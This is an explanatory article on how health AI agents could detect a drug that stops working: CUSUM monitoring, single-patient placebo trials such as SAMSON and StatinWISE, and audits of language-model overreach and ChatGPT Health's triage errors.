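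No window length solves the problem permanently. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), one theoretical guarantee uses a window of 2√(*T* ln *T* / *k*), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *k* is the number of changes. For 100 weeks and one change, the window is 43 weeks, which would be far too slow for a patient in pain. The formula also requires knowing the number of changes in advance. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that with at most one change, no fixed window achieves the best possible long-run performance, because short windows discard useful data and long ones keep misleading data.

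### Watching for a change

An agent can keep its whole record, instead of forgetting it at a steady rate, and watch for signs that the old average no longer fits. A common tool for this is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* explains that the chart dates from 1954 and that hospitals have adopted it from factory quality control.

For the preventive drug, a simple version would start at zero, add 3 points for each bad week and subtract 2 for each good one, but never go below zero. The agent would investigate when the score reaches 9. The points are rounded from a formula in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, and they reflect how strongly each result suggests that the drug helps in 40% of weeks rather than 80%. A bad week is three times as likely at the lower rate, and a good week is half as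 likely.

Three bad weeks in a row set off the alarm, as do some longer runs with good weeks mixed in. If the success rate falls to 40%, the alarm comes after seven or eight weeks on average. If nothing changes, a false alarm comes about once every 121 weeks. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones. The calculation assumes that each week's result is independent of the last. In practice, bad weeks cluster, for instance during a stressful month at work, so false alarms would be more common than calculated.

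*Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control* reports a pilot that used such charts for people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The researchers set each patient's limits from the flare-free periods in three months of home measurements, and clinicians adjusted the limits for patients who had too many needless alerts. An agent would need a similarly stable baseline. If the man's diary begins only when he starts the drug, his first few good months may reflect expectation or luck, but they will still become the chart's baseline.

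The alarm's sensitivity should depend on the response it triggers. Asking "have you missed any tablets lately?" is almost no trouble, so an agent can ask it after two bad weeks. The agent should have more evidence before it recommends seeing a doctor about changing the drug, unless the symptoms are severe.

### The Columbia framework

Some bandit algorithms restart from nothing once they detect a change. A health agent shouldn't, because the old record may hold the only evidence of what the patient was like before a drug, or of why an earlier treatment failed. A Columbia University team published a design in April 2026 that tries to keep such a record open to revision. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, divide the agent's work into four layers:

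- **Coherence** is keeping a consistent account of the patient, including the agent's earlier hypotheses and the reasoning behind them.
- **Continuity** is following up on goals and unanswered questions.
- **Adaptation** is changing the advice, and the assumptions underneath it, as the patient or the medical guidance changes.
- **Agency** is settling how much the agent should lead and how much it should leave to the patient.

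Lin and colleagues illustrate the layers with endometriosis, a chronic inflammatory condition that causes pelvic pain and fatigue and can affect fertility. Their imagined agent stores a hypothesis, for example that the patient's pain gets worse two days before a period when she has slept badly, along with her reasons for trying each therapy. Weeks later it asks whether a new hormonal treatment has reduced her mid-cycle pain. If her priority shifts from pain relief to having a child, the agent changes its advice. It offers more structured guidance during a flare and less as she becomes more confident. If a strategy that used to help stops working, the agent "revises its model rather than attributing divergence to non-adherence".

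No patient has used this agent. The framework is a set of design goals drawn from about 40 earlier studies and the team's own discussions. There is no evidence yet that an agent can meet these goals or that patients would do better if it did.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between coherence and adaptation. An agent that holds on to its account too firmly turns a tentative guess into a lasting belief, while one that revises too readily breaks the patient's history into unrelated episodes and may make her explain herself again. Choosing between a long window and a short one involves the same tradeoff. They want the agent to respond to meaningful changes and ignore passing ones, but they don't give a rule, such as a CUSUM limit, for telling the two apart.

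They also suggest labelling each hypothesis as tentative or confirmed and recording where it came from. That would have helped with the red wine, which went into the man's profile as a fact after two bad evenings. It wouldn't be enough for the preventive drug, because a hypothesis confirmed in August can be wrong by October. Each label would also need a date and a scheduled recheck.

### Missed doses or a failing drug

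An agent has good reason not to blame the patient first. Lin and colleagues note that people with endometriosis often feel dismissed by clinicians, and an agent that responds to a report of worse pain by questioning the patient's honesty would add to that. But missed doses are among the most likely explanations. Chapman and Chan (2025), in *Medication nonadherence*, estimate that 30% to 50% of patients who start a treatment don't take it as prescribed. They also stress that the same person's habits vary over time, so an agent's belief that a patient takes his tablets reliably can also become outdated.

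A wrong guess in the other direction can be serious. *Evaluating Severe Therapy-Resistant Asthma in Children* describes a 15-year-old girl who kept having asthma attacks despite a prescription for high-dose inhaled steroids. She and her parents said she took over 90% of her doses, but she had collected less than a quarter of the medicine. When someone watched her take it, her lung function returned to normal and the attacks stopped. An agent that believed the family and concluded that steroids didn't work for her might have steered her towards a stronger drug she didn't need.

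Asking patients whether they have missed doses may not reveal the truth. *The use of inhaled corticosteroids in pediatric asthma* cites a study of 140 children in which objective measurement showed that 75% took less than 80% of their doses, but only 6% reported doing so. Even if all of those 6% were right, a child who reported good adherence had about a 73% chance of having taken less than 80%. Other groups report more accurately. Chapman and Chan cite an American study of people taking HIV prevention drugs, in which urine tests contradicted only 12% to 15% of those who reported perfect adherence. An agent shouldn't assume that patients will be franker with software than with a doctor, though they might be.

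Asthma specialists have a better test for some patients. Inflamed airways release more nitric oxide, and inhaled steroids usually bring the level down. *Assessment of adherence to corticosteroids in asthma* reviews studies in which patients with high levels took their steroid under observation or electronic monitoring, for a week in the first study. If the level falls sharply, the drug works and the patient had probably been missing doses. When checked against six months of prescription records, the test identified 78% of the patients who had been missing doses and cleared 92% of the rest. If the probability of missed doses was 50% before the test, a sharp fall would raise it to about 91%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 19%.

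The test also shows why Lin and colleagues' warning is needed. According to *Longitudinal changes in sputum and blood inflammatory mediators during FeNO suppression testing*, about a third of patients still have high nitric oxide and troublesome asthma when objective monitoring confirms that they take high-dose steroids. Telling these patients to take their steroids more reliably would only delay a change of treatment.

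It is therefore better for the agent to check early for missed doses, without assuming that they explain the problem. Until the agent knows what the patient has taken, it can't tell whether the drug has failed. Lin and colleagues seem to accept this in their heart failure example, where the agent looks for missed doses together with rising weight. The agent can also ask about doses through the patient's routine, such as whether evenings have been harder lately. Chapman and Chan cite a study of people with type 2 diabetes who missed more evening pills than morning ones.

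### Which explanation, and who should act on it

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, so a few well-chosen questions and tests can usually narrow the list.

| Possible explanation | What would help to confirm it | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Missed doses | Refill dates, an electronic dose counter, or a period of observed doses | The agent can help with the routine; a clinician should advise on restarting after a long gap |
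| Antibodies to a biologic drug | Blood tests for the drug and for antibodies | Clinician |
| Disease progression, infection or another complication | Examination, laboratory tests or scans | Clinician, urgently if symptoms are severe |
| Tolerance | Whether the effect returns after a planned break or dose change | Clinician, for any prescribed drug |
| Painkiller overuse | Days of use per month, and headache days before and after use increased | The agent can count and warn; a clinician should plan withdrawal if it is likely to be difficult |
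| Fading placebo response | A blinded comparison with placebo | Clinician |
| A changed life | Dates of changes in sleep, work, diet or other medicines | The agent can suggest small, reversible changes and leave the drug alone |

In Crohn's disease, blood tests can help distinguish between causes of treatment failure that feel the same to the patient. If a test finds antibodies to the drug and no detectable drug, this suggests that the immune system is removing it. A low drug level without antibodies suggests that the body clears the drug quickly or, with adalimumab, which patients often inject at home, that the patient has missed injections. If there is plenty of drug in the blood and the gut is still inflamed, the inflammation is probably driven by a pathway that the drug does not block. Chanchlani and colleagues found that raising the infliximab dose was least likely to keep patients on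 the drug when antibodies had removed it, so an agent that recommended a higher dose would often be wrong for this group. Test results can also go out of date. Of 70 infliximab patients who had antibodies when they lost response and took a second test at least four weeks later, 13 tested negative.

A language model can ask about doses, line up the dates and prepare this evidence for an appointment. It can't examine an abdomen for a narrowed bowel, and it shouldn't tell anyone to stop or increase a prescribed drug based on a symptom chart. Most people can manage painkiller withdrawal at home with support, but Melchior and colleagues say hospital treatment may be appropriate for severe overuse, for withdrawal from opioids or barbiturates, or after a failed attempt at home.

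The record an agent saves after a drug stops working can affect treatment years later. Wu, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Biologic and small-molecule therapies for inflammatory bowel disease*, report that the chance of remission on a second TNF-blocking drug depends on why the patient stopped the first. It was 61% for those who couldn't tolerate the first drug, 45% for those who lost response and 30% for those who never responded. An entry that reads "infliximab doesn't work" leaves out that reason. An entry such as "Infliximab helped for 14 months, then symptoms returned with antibodies on two tests" would let the next doctor see that the patient had responded and then lost response.

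## Blinded and randomised trials in single patients

The man with migraine could find out whether his preventive drug still works by comparing it with a placebo, without knowing which he is taking. Doctors call this an N-of-1 trial, or single-patient trial. One person switches back and forth between treatments in random order, and the result applies to that person. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in medicine to 1953, but it had no effective champion until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up thirty years later. Since then, just over 2,000 patients have taken part in published N-of-1 trials.

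### Six bottles and a coin

Suppose a pharmacist packs six numbered bottles for a man who gets headaches. Each bottle holds enough tablets for four weeks. Three contain the drug and three contain an identical placebo. The bottles are paired, one of each kind, and a coin toss decides which comes first in each pair. The man takes them in order and records his headaches every day. Neither he nor his doctor knows which bottles contain the drug until the end, when they compare his headache days on the drug with those on placebo.

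The coin toss is unrelated to anything in his life, so bad nights and stressful months fall on drug and placebo weeks alike, apart from chance. He also can't start the drug on his worst day, so regression to the mean no longer makes it look better than it is. Pairing the treatments accounts for slow drift, because if his headaches ease every spring, he takes both during that improvement. And because he doesn't know which one he is taking, he expects the same from every bottle.

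Carryover occurs when some of the drug is still acting after the patient starts a placebo bottle. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) recommends a washout, which can be either a gap between treatments or an adjustment in the analysis. The simplest adjustment is to ignore the data from the first week of each bottle.

Repeating the comparison guards against luck. If the drug does nothing, it will still beat the placebo in all three pairs one time in eight. With five pairs the chance falls to one in 32, but the trial takes 40 weeks. Daily scores provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would, because bad days cluster. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that a standard t-test, which assumes independent measurements, can then produce a false positive.

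The analysis can go wrong even when the design is sound. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a self-experiment on sleep and blood sugar, in which some of the eight three-day periods began with a night of four hours' sleep or less. Only one of the two participants collected enough data. In the first analysis, short sleep raised that person's blood sugar slightly (p = 0.02). After the researchers adjusted their statistical model, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66). An AI agent can try dozens of models in a minute, so it should choose one before the trial starts.

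### When the design doesn't fit

The treatment has to start working within one period and wear off soon afterwards. A drug that needs six months to show a benefit would take years to test this way, and an operation can't be tested this way because it can't be undone. Daza makes the same point about skills, since a patient can't easily unlearn a breathing technique.

Single-patient trials are easiest to run and interpret when the condition is chronic and stable, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*. *N-of-1 trials*, a 2023 review, excludes illnesses that clear up by themselves and those with infrequent symptoms. For example, a trial in someone who has two migraines a year would take decades.

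Stopping treatment is dangerous for some patients. No one should replace insulin with a placebo in type 1 diabetes. Suddenly stopping propranolol, a common migraine preventive, can cause chest pain or a heart attack in people with heart disease. In Crohn's disease, a break from infliximab makes antibodies against the drug more likely, so a trial that interrupts treatment could make the drug stop working for that patient.

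### A year of statins, placebos and empty bottles

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but most people who start taking them later stop, usually because of side effects. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the SAMSON trial, which tested whether the statin itself caused these side effects. The trial recruited 60 people in the UK who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often muscle aches, that had begun within two weeks of starting. They had tried a median of two statins and did not intend to take them again.

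Each person received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained atorvastatin (20 mg a day), four contained placebo and four were empty, in random order. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day in a phone app. If they found a month's tablets intolerable, they could stop taking them early and start the next bottle on schedule. For the main comparison, the researchers used estimated scores for the remaining days of that month, because the real scores after stopping would have understated the symptoms people had while taking the tablets.

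| Type of month | Mean symptom score | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

Compared with taking no tablets, placebo tablets raised the score by 7.4 points and statin tablets raised it by 8.3. So the increase with placebo was about 90% of the increase with statins. The 0.9-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

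Howard and colleagues call that 90% the nocebo ratio. They had planned to calculate it for each patient and then average the results. But some patients had fewer symptoms on statins than on nothing, which made their ratios absurd, and the average came out at 2.2 with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. On the advice of an independent statistician, they instead pooled the patients' scores before calculating the ratio. Changing a trial's main measure after results start to come in is usually a bad sign, but it does little damage here because they reported both versions and the scores in the table don't depend on the ratio.

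*Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* dates the term "nocebo effect" to 1961. The symptoms are real, and *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) compares them to the palpitations and sweating of someone facing an armed robber. The expectation of harm that causes them can come from friends, news stories or the leaflet in the packet. The empty bottles made it possible to measure the effect, because without them a high symptom score on placebo might only have reflected the aches that people in their sixties have anyway.

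Some participants in SAMSON differed widely from the average. Participant 53 had almost no symptoms all year. Participant 10 had intense symptoms throughout, including in the months without tablets. Participant 45's symptoms worsened about equally on statin and placebo tablets. Howard, Wood and Francis think participant 43 may have had a true side effect of the drug. An agent would therefore be wrong to tell every patient with muscle pain, based on SAMSON, that the pain is a nocebo effect.

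Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again, even though all 60 had abandoned them before it. Ten of those 30 had stopped at least one month's tablets early during the trial. Of the 25 who had not restarted and had no plans to, 18 gave side effects as the reason. A doctor and a nurse had discussed the results with each participant, and this conversation may partly explain why people restarted. The trial could not test this because it had no comparison group that had the conversation without the trial.

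### What an agent would have made of the diaries

In SAMSON, the timing of symptoms didn't distinguish the statin from placebo. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions with the statin and on 60% with placebo. The size of the increase at the start didn't distinguish them either. Before the trial, an agent keeping one of these patients' diaries might have recorded muscle pain that appeared within two weeks of the first tablet, faded within days of the last, and came back with a second statin. Patients and doctors often take this pattern as proof that the drug is responsible, and an agent trained on what doctors write would probably do the same.

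The agent would have made the same mistake with a better diary. With a full year of daily scores, and statin months and tablet-free months in random order but no placebo, it would compare 16.3 in the statin months with 8.0 in the tablet-free months. It would correctly conclude that these patients feel about twice as bad when they take statins and that the difference is not due to chance, but it would wrongly attribute the difference to the statin itself. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident in that error, because the patients always know what they have taken.

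Real diaries are worse than that, because people stop taking a tablet when they feel terrible and restart it when they feel well. Howard and colleagues write that such home experiments replace uncertainty with "confident, incorrect conclusions".

The agent would presumably save "intolerant of statins" to the patient's profile, and perhaps suggest asking for a different statin. Twelve of the SAMSON participants had already tried four or more regimens. Howard and colleagues suspect that a clinician who responds to symptoms by changing the dose or the drug strengthens the patient's belief that statins are the cause. An agent that asks about muscle pain every evening might also strengthen that belief, though neither statin trial tested this.

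The cause of the symptoms matters even if the patient feels ill on the tablets either way. Patients who stop taking statins give up a benefit that Howard, Wood and Francis illustrate with an analysis of over 170,000 people, in which statins cut major vascular events by more than 20%. Explaining the cause can also change what people are able to tolerate, as the ten who stopped early and later restarted suggest.

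### StatinWISE

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger series, run at about the same time in British general practices. The series enrolled 200 people who had stopped a statin, or were considering stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was to take atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three, in random order. They were to score their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each period, by which time the previous treatment should have worn off.

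In StatinWISE, the average symptom score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. After adjusting for people contributing different numbers of periods, the difference was 0.11 points in the statin's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.36 points in its favour to 0.14 against it. This rules out an important average harm at this dose. The trial can't show how much of the pain was a nocebo effect, because it had no months without tablets.

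Patients also received their own results. Of the 113 who finished and discussed them, 17 had scores at least one point higher on the statin, and the researchers told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. This caution was justified, because with only three periods of each kind, a one-point gap will sometimes arise by chance. Nine of the 17 planned to take statins anyway, as did 65 of the other 96. In total, 74 people said they had restarted or would, which is two thirds of those who finished but only 37% of those who began. An intention is also weaker evidence than SAMSON's count of people who were taking the drug six months later.

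### Pain patients who designed their own trials

Both statin projects tested one suspected drug, which the researchers had chosen. A self-management agent would more often deal with a patient who has several imperfect options, and the PREEMPT study is closer to that situation. Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, randomised 215 Californians with chronic muscle, bone or joint pain. Half received usual care. The other half worked with their clinicians to design single-patient trials of two treatments, such as ibuprofen against naproxen or a painkiller against massage. The trials lasted 4 to 12 weeks. An app set the order of treatments, reminded patients to switch and collected daily reports of pain and side effects. The trials had no placebos, and patients knew which treatment they were on.

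After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The improvement was 1.4 points larger in the trial group, on a scale from 41 to 78, but the confidence interval included zero. Pain intensity and satisfaction with care were no better in the trial group. Patients in that group reported more shared decision-making about their medication, and 88% said the app could help people like them.

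A later analysis, *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021), suggests why such a popular tool achieved so little. Only 24% of the 87 people who had completed their trials had a statistically clear result showing which treatment was better for pain. Counting any improvement in pain, along with three of five other symptoms, raised the share to 63%, but many of those differences must have been noise. Most patients had also entered their current treatment, or something close to it, as one of the two options. If two treatments are about equally good, finding the better one won't relieve much pain.

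Patients didn't always accept a clear result. Before the trial, 62 of the 87 preferred one treatment. By the strict standard, the results supported that preference for nine of them, contradicted it for three and were unclear for 50. None of the three changed their minds, though they may have had good reasons, such as cost or years of experience with the treatment. This is the opposite of over-reliance, but three patients are too few to show how common it is. At least 74% of those with unclear results still formed a definite preference, which is harder to justify from the data.

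### Randomising every prompt

In a micro-randomised trial, software randomises brief advice, often several times a day. The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Its first trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion and, if so, whether to suggest a walk or a break from sitting. The researchers counted steps over the next 30 minutes and compared moments with and without a suggestion. With 44 people, 42 days and up to five moments a day, the trial had up to 9,240 moments to compare, so even a small group could produce a useful result.

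On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, or 14%, which was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 24%, while those about sitting had no detectable effect. The effect was largest at the start of the study, when suggestions raised the count by 66% on average and suggestions to walk more than doubled it, but it fell steeply over the following weeks. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* describes the same decline in a six-week study of motivational texts to students.

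If an agent had tested its prompts in the first week and saved the conclusion "walking reminders work", that conclusion would have been right at the time but increasingly wrong by the sixth week. HeartSteps detected the change because the app kept randomising whether to send a suggestion. If the app had switched to sending every suggestion once they seemed to work, there would have been no moments without a suggestion for comparison.

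Daza explains that a micro-randomised trial estimates the average effect of a prompt across a group at a given moment, while an N-of-1 trial estimates the effect in one particular person. As a micro-randomised trial, HeartSteps couldn't show whether the reminders worked for a given user. Extra steps over half an hour also don't prove that anyone walked more that day, because some people may have taken their usual walk earlier.

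The researchers hadn't selected these participants for chronic illness, and *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* describes those in a year-long successor study as overweight but otherwise healthy. For someone with arthritis or heart failure, a reminder to walk on a bad day could be useless or even harmful. Later versions are meant for people with health problems. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) presents a learning algorithm for people with mildly raised blood pressure, and a trial listing on Decentrialz describes a three-month pilot with 60 people in or just out of cardiac rehabilitation.

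### AI as the trial's planner

A language model could do much of the paperwork that keeps single-patient (N-of-1) trials rare. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, propose using an AI model to suggest treatments and an N-of-1 trial to test them. They doubt that prediction alone is enough, and cite models that predicted how well schizophrenia treatments would work within one clinical trial but did no better than chance in others.

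Their example is an invented patient, Alice, who has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates the probability that each of four options is the best one for her, and those above 25% go to trial. Regular sleep (32%) and magnesium (30%) qualify, while caffeine reduction and propranolol don't. Alice then spends 12 weeks rotating between magnesium, a sleep routine and placebo, with two two-week periods of each. The software would stop the trial if her symptoms crossed a preset limit. Trials of supplements and habits would require educational materials and the patient's consent, trials of common medicines would require a clinician's oversight, and trials of surgery and chemotherapy would not be allowed.

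Konigorski and colleagues imagine that the trial might leave a 90% probability that magnesium gives Alice at least two fewer migraine days a month. The trial would need luck to produce a result that clear, because she spends only four weeks on each option and would usually have about 11 migraine days in that time. Even if magnesium did nothing and every day carried the same risk, she would have at least two fewer migraine days on magnesium than on placebo about a third of the time. She would know when she was following the sleep routine, so that part of the trial can't be blind. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from patients.

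An agent can randomise the order of treatments, send reminders and analyse the results, but it can't make a placebo that looks like the patient's tablets. SAMSON had its placebo specially manufactured. Herrett and colleagues suggest ready-made trial packs for use in ordinary care, which would solve this problem for statins at least. The agent probably shouldn't have access to the allocation code, because if it chats with the patient every evening, it has many chances to reveal which treatment they are taking.

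### The price of an answer

These trials are most useful for correcting wrong inferences about treatments, but they can also expose some outdated beliefs. Two SAMSON participants had each stopped two statin regimens because of symptoms that never returned during the trial. Without blinding, as in PREEMPT, the random order still protects against coincidence and bad timing, but not against expectation. A result describes only the months in which the patient took the tablets, so if a drug proves effective in March and stops working in October, the trial will be no more useful than the diary.

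The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. The man would need 24 weeks to answer one question with his six bottles, and testing 20 suspected triggers one after another would take more than nine years. It makes sense to save the method for decisions that matter, such as whether to stay on a drug for life, and to settle the chocolate question with a faster method.

These trials can also be unpleasant for patients. In SAMSON, 31 of 60 people stopped their tablets early in at least one month because they found them too unpleasant, and five left the trial because of severe symptoms. In StatinWISE, 43% didn't finish. Most StatinWISE participants already had cardiovascular disease, and about a quarter were still taking a statin when they joined. Completing the trial left those people without the statin's protection for the six months of the year they spent on a placebo, even though the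 drug was probably not causing the pain for most of them.

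## Audits of what models say about a patient's data and symptoms

A single-patient trial takes months, so the man with migraine won't run many. Most of the time he will ask his agent why Tuesday was so bad, or whether tonight's symptoms can wait, and get an answer in seconds. Researchers can audit answers like these in bulk by giving a model a fixed set of cases and scoring its replies by set rules. One audit from 2026 examines how models explain unusual days in people's phone and sensor data. Another tests how soon ChatGPT Health tells people to seek care.

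### Explaining an unusual day

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from three studies of American college students. The data covered 45 students from StudentLife, which lasted a single term, and 237 from GLOBEM and 150 from CollegeExperience, which both ran for several years. The researchers picked days when a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the readings followed a bell curve, about one day in six would qualify, so many of these drops probably had no particular cause.

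This gave 829 days. Three models each explained every day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of data and two sets of instructions, for a total of 14,922 explanations. The smallest amount covered activity, sleep and mood over three days, ending with the unusual one. The middle amount added signals such as calls, conversation and phone use. The largest added the academic calendar and, depending on the dataset, either location or the student's own classes and deadlines.

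The open instructions asked the model what might have contributed to the day and mildly reminded it to separate observations from interpretations. The bounded instructions told the model to use only the listed data, avoid unsupported causes, treat missing values as missing and express uncertainty when the evidence was weak.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" marked a form of epistemic overreach, which means implying more than the available data can justify. For example, a model overreaches if it says a student was stressed when the data contain nothing about stress, even if the student really was stressed that day. The score is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes". The table gives the mean score under open instructions, then under bounded ones.

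| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

A score of 0.15 means slightly more than two forms of overreach per explanation. The averages look low partly because four of the 16 questions concern timing, and the models almost never put events in the wrong order. Under open instructions, the judge answered "yes" to the questions about unsupported causes 39% of the time for StudentLife, 30% for GLOBEM and 33% for CollegeExperience. Overconfidence came next, at 23% to 26%, followed by unsupported diagnoses and states of mind, at 17% to 22%. The models often described the bad day correctly and then blamed it on something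 like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. Getting the order right does little to prevent unsupported explanations, since the man with the diary also correctly recorded that he ate chocolate before his headache.

In one GLOBEM case, the data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day and flagged it as poor sleep. GPT-5 nano described the value as unusual for that student and suggested reasons for it. The judge marked the reasons as overreach, but none of the 16 questions covers whether the model identified the reading as impossible. Patients' watches also produce errors, and an agent that explains every reading will sometimes give reasons for a false value caused by a sensor or software fault.

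Zhu and colleagues count "possibly stress" as overreach if the data contain no evidence of stress, even though the model was following open instructions that asked what "may have contributed". This is strict for a single chat, since a doctor would also list possibilities. It is more reasonable for an agent with a memory, because the agent can drop the "possibly" when it saves the answer.

### Stricter instructions and more data

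Bounded instructions cut the mean score by 42% in StudentLife, 40% in GLOBEM and 37% in CollegeExperience. Most of the drop came from GPT-5 nano, whose scores fell by about 60%. Qwen's scores fell by only 6% in CollegeExperience. Adding such an instruction to an agent is easy, but a developer would need to test whether it works on the model the agent uses.

Bounded instructions also leave plenty of overreach. In one StudentLife case, a student had barely moved and slept nearly 14 hours. Under these instructions, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason conclusively, but then offered possible reasons. The judge marked five of the 16 items.

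Giving the models more data did not reliably improve their scores. Under open instructions, scores on StudentLife stayed at about 0.17 at all three data levels. Scores fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but these falls came entirely from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 nano scored slightly worse with the most data than with the least on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as a deadline help a model produce a plausible explanation without showing that it is true. An agent with access to more of a patient's life can check for confounding, but it also has more events that it could mistake for causes.

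These results may not apply to the agents that patients use. All three models were small, and larger ones might overreach less. However, Llama, the smaller of the two open models, had the lowest scores, perhaps because it mostly repeated the numbers. The students also weren't chosen for being ill. A patient's record contains more real causes of bad days, such as flare-ups and changes of medicine, and more details that a model could mistake for causes.

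The scoring is another weak point. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the drop from open to bounded instructions. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes most random disagreement, but not a consistent bias in Claude, the judge. The published agreement figures compare the two researchers with each other, so they don't measure whether Claude judged as either of them would have. The large gap between errors about causes and errors about timing is therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

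### ChatGPT Health and two flare-ups

Under-triage, which means advising slower or lesser care than the symptoms require, can kill. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged just over half of emergencies, a result that was widely reported. They ran the test on 9–11 January 2026, soon after the product's launch, and published it in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

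The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with test results and vital signs and one without. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the 60 cases covered 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency using medical guidelines. The team entered each case 16 times, which produced 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

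- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency room now

Only D was acceptable for 64 of the responses, and ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of them (51.6%). All 64 concerned a flare-up of a chronic disease, either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin) in a patient with type 1 diabetes.

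| Under-triaged responses | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In one case, an asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Test results showed low oxygen, weak airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide, a combination that guidelines treat as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. In the published examples, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

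In the diabetes case, adding laboratory results made the advice worse. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room every time. With the results, it sometimes recognised early ketoacidosis but called the normal potassium or kidney readings reassuring and advised waiting. Laboratory results did help in mild cases, where the patient could safely stay at home, raising the share of correct answers from 5% to 66%.

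The miss rate of about half is for the two flare-ups, not for all emergencies. In additional tests of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. Including those would lower the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says the problems arose in more complicated cases with an "element of time". People with chronic illnesses often face such cases, because they have had attacks before and need to judge whether the current one is getting worse. The rate for the two flare-ups is therefore more relevant to them than the 17%.

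Some other scenarios also involved long-term conditions or medicines, such as high potassium in a patient with kidney disease and stomach bleeding in a regular user of anti-inflammatory painkillers. ChatGPT Health did much better on these, but the scoring was more lenient because physicians accepted either C or D. Across all 12 scenarios of this kind, 0.5% of answers were less urgent than C.

In borderline cases, where two neighbouring triage levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's triage level shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without it. Few of these shifts can have been dangerous, because only about three of the 480 borderline responses were less urgent than the physicians allowed. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%),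 but the difference could easily be due to chance. A partner who says "it's only your asthma again" might therefore sway a close decision, but these results provide little evidence that such remarks make ChatGPT Health miss an emergency.

### The dispute over the test's format

OpenAI rejected the result. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The company also pointed out that only a limited number of people had access, but this defence became much weaker when the wider release began in July.

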